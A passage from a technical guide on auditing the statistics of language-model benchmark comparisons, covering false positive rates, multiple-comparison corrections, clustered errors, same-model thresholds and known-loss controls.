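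One way around this is to base the expected count on the false positive rate the exact test can actually attain, instead of 5%. The auditor works out that rate for each comparison from its number of discordant questions, then adds up the rates to get the expected number of false positives. The numbers of discordant questions in Bounite and Iklassov's 52 pairs imply an average rate of about 3%, so a sound test should have found one or two significant pairs, not two or three. In the 198 pairs where each case had its own tool order, it should have found about six, and it found three. The pairs share so many runs that neither result is surprising.

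The other is to spread each p-value randomly over its step. If $p_{>}$ is the probability of a more uneven split than the observed one, $p_{=}$ the probability of a split exactly as uneven, and $V$ a random number between 0 and 1, then

$$u = p_{>} + V\,p_{=}$$

is evenly spread when both arms are the same model and their questions vary independently. For a split of 9 to 1, $u$ falls somewhere between 0.002 and 0.021. These values are suitable for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but only for checking a rule. Nobody should decide whether a real model is better by drawing a random number.

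Xu and colleagues may have missed this point. They replaced the flawed rule with an exact test on each problem. Without correction for multiple testing, it gave 13 false findings in 660 tests, or 2%. They call this close to the nominal rate of 5%, but a 5% rate would have given about 33. The shortfall is probably harmless, because an exact test has few possible outcomes on problems that the model almost never solves.

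A low false positive rate can also mean that the test rarely produced a result. Ali simulated 300 sets of answers to check a test for patterns in the errors of 24 models, and one version gave a false positive in 0.7% of them. But that version produces a result only if its assumed statistical model of the answers passes a preliminary check, which happened in 23% of the simulations. In those simulations, the false positive rate was about 3%. An audit of a benchmark should therefore report how many comparisons ended without a p-value.

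### A whole table of models

Most reports compare more than two models, and the chance of at least one false claim grows with the number of pairs. Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level, without correcting for multiple comparisons, produced at least one false difference in 19.2% of the simulations.

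If the six tests were independent, the figure would be $1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$. It is lower because pairs that share a model tend to be wrong together, just as pairs that share a run do in an audit. The same reasoning gives the rate for larger tables, assuming that all the models are equally good and equally noisy:

| Models in the table | Pairs | Chance of at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
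| 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 6 | 20% |
| 6 | 15 | 37% |
| 10 | 45 | 63% |

An auditor can test this by running one model once for each row in the report, labelling the runs as different models, and applying the report's rule to every pair. Each table now counts as one trial, so an audit that needed 185 independent pairs needs 185 independent tables, or 740 runs for a report on four models. The share of individual pairs with a false difference would still be about 5%, so an auditor who counted only pairs wouldn't notice the problem.

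Holm's correction limits the chance of any false claim in the table to 5%. For $M$ comparisons:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/M$, the next with $0.05/(M-1)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is above its cut-off. Only the comparisons before it count as significant.

The Bonferroni correction is simpler and stricter, since it compares every p-value with $0.05/M$. When no model is really better than another, the two methods produce a false claim in exactly the same tables, those where the smallest p-value is below $0.05/M$. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, Bonferroni reduced the rate from 19.2% to 4.2%.

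Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards with either method. One of those three was borderline, because another, equally defensible analysis gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0033.

Leaderboards for coding agents fare worse. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Wei-Jung Huang (2026) examined the 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, giving each code repository equal weight. When each pair was considered separately, only five had a reliable winner under a rule that also required a lead of at least 2 points. No pair had a reliable winner when the intervals were made wide enough to cover all 45 pairs at once.

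If someone chose two agents before seeing the results, an ordinary interval for that pair is enough. A claim about which agent leads, or which agents form a top tier, depends on comparisons between all the pairs, so it needs wider intervals.

Correcting for the number of comparisons doesn't fix error bars that are too narrow, and narrow bars inflate the false positive rate by a larger factor at stricter cut-offs. Suppose narrow bars give each test a false positive rate of 10% instead of 5%. Four models give six comparisons, so Holm's first cut-off is 0.05/6, or 0.8%, but p-values below it would occur about 2.7% of the time, and about 12% of tables would contain a false claim.

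The correction also means that tests using whole runs as their unit need more runs. One of Bounite and Iklassov's tests compares the gap between two arms with the gaps from every other way of dividing the same runs between them. With four runs per arm there are 70 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. They were making six comparisons, so no result, however clear, could have passed Holm's first cut-off of 0.0083. With six runs per arm there are 924 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.0022.

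The same problem of multiple comparisons arises in audits that cover many settings. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) checked a test for interactions between factors in language model audits, using 200 data sets with no real interaction in each of twelve settings. The measured false positive rates ranged from 3.5% to 9.0%, and eleven of the twelve intervals contained 5%. The exception was the 9.0% rate, with an interval from 5.4% to 13.9%. Across twelve settings, a sound test would produce at least one rate that high about one time in eight, so this result justifies rechecking that setting but not rejecting the test.

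*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) simulated its tests of a model's confidence in 46 settings and reran one that seemed to give too many false positives. In that setting, 126 of 2,000 simulations gave a false positive, a rate of 6.3% with an interval that excluded 5%. The rerun, with a new random seed, gave 4.7%. About two of 46 such intervals should miss 5% by chance, so the first result was not alarming. But an auditor who reruns only the failures and keeps the better result will pass nearly every setting. It is safer to fix the size of the rerun in advance and judge the setting by the new data alone.

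## Acting on the result: after a failed audit and after a passed one

A false positive rate far from the nominal level can have several causes, which need different fixes. Running more than one version of the audit usually narrows down the possible causes.

### Finding the cause of a failure

| What the auditor finds | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Too many false positives with the same questions in both arms | Something moved whole runs, such as server load | Mix the arms in one queue and see whether the rate falls |
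| Too many only when the arms get different questions | The bars cover reruns alone, or count repeated answers as new questions | Average each question's answers first, then recalculate |
| Too many only when each arm gets whole clusters | Questions on one passage or repository go right or wrong together | Compare the clustered standard error with the simple one |
| Too many only after retraining | The training seed changes the model's ability | Compare averages over several training runs |
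| Almost none | An unpaired test on shared questions, a shared seed, a cache, or very few discordant questions | Count the changed answers, then apply a paired test |
| One arm wins most of the time | Answer order, a retry prompt, unequal memory or a cache | Swap the arms' positions and compare the requests |

An auditor can detect a steady advantage for one arm with far fewer comparisons by checking the average gap than by counting false positives. Suppose one arm of the 500-question example scores 1 point higher on average because it has more memory. The paired test's false positive rate rises only from 5% to 8.5%, and an auditor would need about 360 comparisons for an 80% chance of noticing the rise. But the expected gap is now 1 point instead of zero. With 30 comparisons, the average gap has a standard error of $1.83/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.33$ points, so a 1-point advantage is about three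 standard errors from zero.

An auditor can often test a suspected cause on existing runs by comparing pairs that differ in it with pairs that don't. Chen and colleagues found that pairs of runs with different server fingerprints varied about as much as pairs with the same one, so the server's configuration didn't explain their rerun noise. Changing the suspected cause on purpose gives stronger evidence, as Xu and colleagues did by sending their requests one at a time.

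### Choosing a repair

Suppose the audit uncovers the 1.5-point run-level disturbance that raised the paired test's false positive rate to 20% (and left the unpaired test's at a harmless-looking 4.2%). The standard error of the gap should then be 2.80 points instead of 1.83, and the smallest significant gap rises from 3.6 points to 5.5. For scores that someone has already published, widening the bar like this is the only option. An evaluator who can run the models again has better ones:

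| Repair | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the bar, one run per model | 2.80 points | 5.5 points |
| Mix both models in one queue, one run each | 1.83 points | 3.6 points |
| Average five runs per model, one session for each model | 2.27 points | 4.5 points |
| Average five runs per model, every run on a different day | 1.25 points | 2.5 points |

Five runs in one session help much less than five runs on different days, because they all share that session's disturbance. (If the evaluator has to estimate the spread from those ten runs, the correct cut-off from Student's t-distribution raises the last figure to 2.9 points.)

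Mixing the models in one queue gives a large improvement without extra runs, but the evaluator has to do it from the start. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a case where this wasn't done, with coding agents built on Google's Gemma 4 models. One version of an agent solved 20 of 30 tasks and a revised version solved 16. They ran in separate sessions under different loads, so we can't tell from the data whether the revision or the session caused the drop.

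An auditor who knows only the false positive rate $r$ can still work out how much wider the bars should be. The factor is

$$f = \frac{1.96}{z_r}$$

where a standard normal variable lies further than $z_r$ from zero with probability $r$. For a rate of 20%, $z_r$ is 1.28 and the factor is 1.53, which turns 1.83 points into 2.80. The factor inherits the imprecision of the count. Eight false positives in 40 comparisons give a rate of 20% with an interval from about 10% to 35%, so the right factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.1. It also applies only to a benchmark of the same size. With 5,000 questions, the same disturbance would call for bars 3.8 times as wide, so it is safer to estimate the disturbance itself and add its variance.

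If the fault appears only when the arms get different questions, neither mixing the arms nor moving runs to other days will help. Clustered standard errors deal with grouped questions. For question noise in general, more answers per question soon stop being worthwhile. On 99 programming problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found that even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The paper also derives how to divide a budget. If a new, verified problem costs $c_p$ and one more answer costs $c_g$, the best number of answers per problem is

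$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \times \frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance from answer noise and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance from question noise. Their ratio was 0.34 for the median model. If a new problem cost 100 times as much as an answer, the best plan would be about six answers to each problem, though precision changes little near the optimum. The paper's stronger reason for repeating is that two or three runs are enough to estimate the two variances, which a single run can't separate.

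### Using same-model gaps as the threshold

Some evaluators use repeated runs instead of formulas. They run one model many times, record the gaps between its scores, and count a gap between two models as real only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of those gaps. This method is easy to explain and needs no theory of how servers or questions behave. It also accounts for disturbances that affect a whole run, provided that the repeated runs span the same range of days and machines as the runs in the report.

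The first drawback is that a reliable threshold takes many runs. With 20 independent gaps, which take 40 runs, the natural threshold is the largest gap. A new gap between two runs of the same model would exceed a threshold set this way about 5% of the time on average, but the rate for any one threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. With 99 gaps and the fifth largest as the threshold, the range is still about 2% to 10%.

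*DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark for counting in images, can use fewer runs because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve. It repeats each of 18 combinations of model and test condition three times, pools the results into one standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.70$ points, and calls any difference below $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2}$, or 1.93 points, flat. Pooling makes the estimate fairly precise. The right threshold is probably between 1.6 and 2.5 points if all the combinations are equally noisy.

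Some combinations of model and condition may be noisier than others. The spread between the three repeats ranged from 0.19 points for one combination to 2.47 for another, which the paper takes as a sign that noise depends on the model. This is weak evidence, because three runs measure a spread so poorly that 18 equally noisy combinations would show at least this thirteenfold range about 30% of the time. But one model, Kimi-k3, was the noisiest in every condition, so some of the difference is probably real. If so, a pooled threshold would be too low for that model.

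Grynets and colleagues use a coarser rule, under which the difference between two arms has to exceed the sum of their ranges (the best run minus the worst). They call the rule deliberately conservative, which is true with three runs per arm. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of two identical arms would then differ by that much about 1% of the time. With two runs per arm, this would happen 13% of the time, because two runs often land close together by luck and make the range tiny. Their advice to set a separate threshold for each metric is sound. In one of their group's benchmarks, the difference between two arms moved by a median of 14.4 points across identical reruns, and by 32.7 at worst, so a threshold from a steadier metric would have been too low.

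The more serious drawback is that same-model gaps on a fixed benchmark contain no question noise. *A Closed-Form Temporal Readout for Surgical Triplet Recognition* (2026), which tests methods for labelling actions in videos of operations, uses a threshold of 1.62 points, the standard deviation of the gap between two runs that differ only in their seed. This is lenient, since a method no better than its rival would still exceed it about 16% of the time, but the paper also requires a gain on at least four of five portions of the data. For 39 comparisons, it also gives ordinary 95% intervals based on the variation between the five portions. The threshold and the intervals agreed on 35. Three gains had intervals that excluded zero but fell below the threshold, and one exceeded the threshold although its interval included zero. Passing one check therefore doesn't replace passing the other, because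 the seed and the test data are separate sources of chance variation.

Nguyen reports that a changed coding agent succeeded in 118 of 512 attempts, against 97 for the original, on 128 tasks from 19 code repositories. Rerun noise gave the gap a standard deviation of 1.44 points, so the lead of 4.1 points is well above a same-model threshold of about 2.8 points. But a test that treated repositories as clusters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.04, above the limit of 0.025 that Nguyen had fixed in advance. The lead would very probably appear again on the same 128 tasks, but it is much less certain to appear on tasks from other repositories, and Nguyen doesn't call the change an improvement.

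### Why a passed audit can still miss a fault

Unlike two runs of one model, two different models almost never have the same chance of success on every question, even if their averages are equal, because each has its own strengths. A same-model comparison therefore tests error bars under the identical-model null, but a claim that one model is better than another needs error bars that hold under the equal-average null. Error bars can hold under the first null and fail under the second when the models' strengths fall in clusters of questions.

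Take a benchmark of 200 tasks, ten from each of 20 repositories. Two models are equally good on average over all such repositories, but one does better on some repositories and the other on others, so that the true difference between them varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. They disagree on 30% of tasks. The simple paired test calculates

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.30}{200}} \approx 3.87 \text{ points}$$

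as if the 200 differences were independent. Within a repository, however, they have a correlation of $0.15^2/0.30 = 0.075$. With ten tasks per repository, the variance is larger than the test assumes by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.075 = 1.675$, and the true standard error is 5.01 points. The false positive rate is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.96}{\sqrt{1.675}}\right) \approx 13\%$$

When the auditor compares either model with itself, the expected difference is zero in every repository, so the correlation disappears, the factor returns to 1, and the test passes at 5%. Calculating the clustered standard error from the differences between the two real models corrects the error bar and raises the smallest significant gap from 7.6 points to 9.8. Running more self-comparisons won't help, and the arms can't be given different repositories because the paired test needs both arms to answer the same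 questions.

Kotawala found large effects of this kind on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth-ranked model led the fifth by 6.6 points, with much of the gap coming from certain subjects. Treating subjects as clusters made the variance 31.5 times what it was under the simple paired test, so the lead was 2.6 standard errors instead of about 14.6. The fifth model's 1.9-point lead over the sixth went from 4.0 standard errors to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The wider error bars apply only to the claim that one model knows more across school subjects in general, not to claims about new questions in the same 14 subjects.

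### Simulating models that really differ

A simulation can include the uneven differences that a same-model comparison lacks. Nguyen wrote a rule for accepting changes to the agent and simulated it before using it. A change passes only if it meets five conditions:

1. The average gain is at least 3.45 points, the equivalent of two tasks on the competition's 58-task leaderboard.
2. The one-sided p-value is at most 0.025 in a test that treats repositories as clusters.
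3. At least three repositories gain, and the average gain stays positive after removing any one repository.
4. The agent takes at most 1.2 times as long, and infrastructure errors don't rise.
5. No repository loses the equivalent of two solved tasks or more.

The table gives the share of simulated changes that passed.

| Simulated change | 72 tasks, 18 repositories | 200 tasks, 20 repositories |
|---|---|---|
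| No effect, tasks interchangeable | 0.2–1.9% | 0–0.5% |
| No average effect, but it breaks 20% of repositories | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| No effect, but someone drops the worst tasks after seeing the results | 32% | 41% |
| Even gain of 5.2 points | About 60% | About 90% |
| Gain in only four repositories | 16% | 25% |

Only the top row resembles a same-model audit, and there the pass rate is below the test's nominal 2.5%. When the effect varied between repositories, the pass rate was more than three times the nominal rate, even though the test accounts for clusters. One likely reason is that such tests are less reliable when effects are lopsided. Suppose a change helps slightly in most repositories and does serious damage in the rest. If each repository has a 20% chance of being damaged, a set of 20 will contain at most one damaged repository about 7% of the time, and the change will then look like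 a steady improvement. Larger benchmarks don't fix this unless they also include more repositories, and going from 72 tasks to 200 added only two repositories.

Dropping tasks after seeing the results did far more damage than any statistical subtlety. A same-model audit can expose this fault only if the auditor drops tasks in the same way. If the auditor applied the five conditions to complete data, the rule would pass.

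An audit of the final rule also leaves out the choice of which change to test. Nguyen chose each candidate because it had scored best in a smaller trial, and estimates that if five variants were no better than the original, the best of them would still lead it by 2.4 points on average. The first candidate led by 6.2 points in its trial but scored 0.35 points below the original on new tasks. The final tests used new tasks, so the selection couldn't bias them, and none of the three candidates passed.

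### Checking that the rule can find a real difference

A rule that never declares a difference passes every same-model audit. To detect such a rule, an evaluator can include a known-loss control, a comparison with a version of the model known from earlier measurements to be worse.

Kaplan used two "early exit" versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which save time by running only 15 of the model's 28 layers. Every 16 tokens, one of them also recalculated its stored intermediate results exactly, to limit the damage. Before starting, Kaplan recorded predictions from an earlier study. The predicted losses on the judge's 7-point scale were 0.59 points with recalculation and 1.05 without it. The actual losses were 1.07 and 1.67.

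Both losses had the right sign and were in the right order, but each was well over one and a half times the predicted size. Kaplan attributes this to a different temperature and to a new set of hard problems, on which the early-exit versions did especially badly. That is plausible, but the controls then confirm only that the method detects damage, not that it measures the amount correctly.

The controls are also too easy to detect. The 95% interval for the smaller loss extended about 0.2 points on either side, so even error bars five times as wide would have excluded zero. Kaplan had set 0.3 points as the smallest difference worth caring about. A control that loses about 0.3 points would be a much stricter test of whether the bars are too wide.

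A control made Xu and colleagues' main result more convincing by showing that their exact test could detect improvement. The test had found no change in any held-out evaluation of an untrained model, but a test that never detects anything would have given the same result. When they trained the model on a stronger model's answers, the test detected improvement on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved. Three forms of self-training improved 0 to 2 of them. Without the control, that result could have meant either that self-training did little or that the test couldn't detect improvement.

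If a benchmark's answers are saved, an auditor can plant a loss without running the model again. In the 500-question example, changing 25 randomly chosen correct answers in one arm to wrong ones lowers that arm's score by exactly 5 points, and the paired test should detect this in about 70% of comparisons. But real differences are often spread less evenly over the questions than a planted loss. In Nguyen's simulations, the larger benchmark detected an even gain about 90% of the time, but a gain confined to four repositories only 25% of the time.

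Even under a rule with good sensitivity, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two versions are equal. Kaplan declares two versions equivalent only if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely within ±0.3 points. Storing the model's numbers in four bits passed this test, with a difference of +0.01 points and a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.12. In Nguyen's experiment of 4,620 runs, none of four changes to how prompts reached the model had a detectable effect, but the intervals still allowed a loss of 5.1 points from one change and a gain of 3.5 from another.

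### Checking a published report without running anything

If a report releases a right-or-wrong mark for every question and model, readers can count the discordant questions and apply the exact paired test, or group the questions and calculate clustered standard errors from the differences. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that average scores can't replace these marks, because they don't contain the correlation between the two models' answers. It also warns that tasks with the same name may have started from different states, in which case they don't form a pair. If each model made several attempts, it adds, choosing which attempts to pair after seeing the results biases the comparison.

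The same records can be used for a rough audit of the rule. *Measured or Real?* shuffled the models' names separately on each question, which makes all the models equal, and counted how often its rule still flagged any difference. Over 200 shuffles for each of four benchmarks, the rate was between 5.0% and 7.0%, consistent with the nominal 5%. This checks the formula and the correction for multiple comparisons, but like recombining stored answers, it can't reveal a run-level disturbance.

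Shuffling question by question also breaks up clusters. A reader who suspects clustering can subtract the overall gap between two models from each question's difference, then choose repositories at random and reverse the sign of every difference in them. In the example with 20 repositories, the simple paired test would find a difference about 13% of the time, so this version does test the equal-average null.

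Kotawala suggests that reports also state whether the benchmark was large enough for the gap they claim. The resolution ratio divides the actual number of questions by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% probability. For a gap of $z$ standard errors it is

$$q = \left(\frac{z}{2.80}\right)^2$$

For one pair of models, $q$ contains no more information than the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges, but it is easier to act on. The borderline HellaSwag comparison, with a p-value of 0.049, has a $q$ of about 0.5, so reliably testing a gap that size would take about twice as many questions.

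If only scores and the number of questions are available, a reader has to use the unpaired test. Chandrahas applied it to nine models' MMLU scores from the Llama 3 report, with Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. The unpaired test is usually too strict for models that answered the same questions, so Chandrahas describes three as an upper limit. The true number may well be zero. All three gaps were between 2.1 and 2.4 unpaired standard errors, and if the neighbours' answers had a correlation of 0.5, near the bottom of the range that Kotawala found on MMLU-Pro, all three would be significant in a paired test. The calculation also assumes that the nine scores came from comparable setups, which isn't stated in the source.

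Scores alone are enough to catch one common fault. If a model answers each of $N$ independent questions $K$ times and averages a score of $p$, a standard error that allows for new questions has to lie between

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{NK}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

because repeated answers to one question are worth somewhere between one answer and $K$ independent ones. Nguyen's original agent solved about 20% of 128 tasks with four attempts at each, which gives limits of 1.75 and 3.5 points. Its standard error from rerun noise alone was 1.01 points. Nguyen says plainly that this figure covers only reruns of the same tasks, but a reader who met it without that explanation could still tell that it left out question noise.

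A single run cannot reveal a run-level disturbance, however detailed its records. To detect one, a reader needs at least the dates and machines of the runs, and preferably two runs of the same model. Reports sometimes contain such a pair without presenting it as a check, because researchers often rerun a baseline alongside each new method. Nguyen's original agent ran twice on the same 128 tasks and succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in the first run and 97 of 512 in the second. That gap of 1.17 percentage points is about 0.8 of the standard deviation expected from rerun noise, so it gives no sign of a disturbance, though one pair could easily miss a moderate one.
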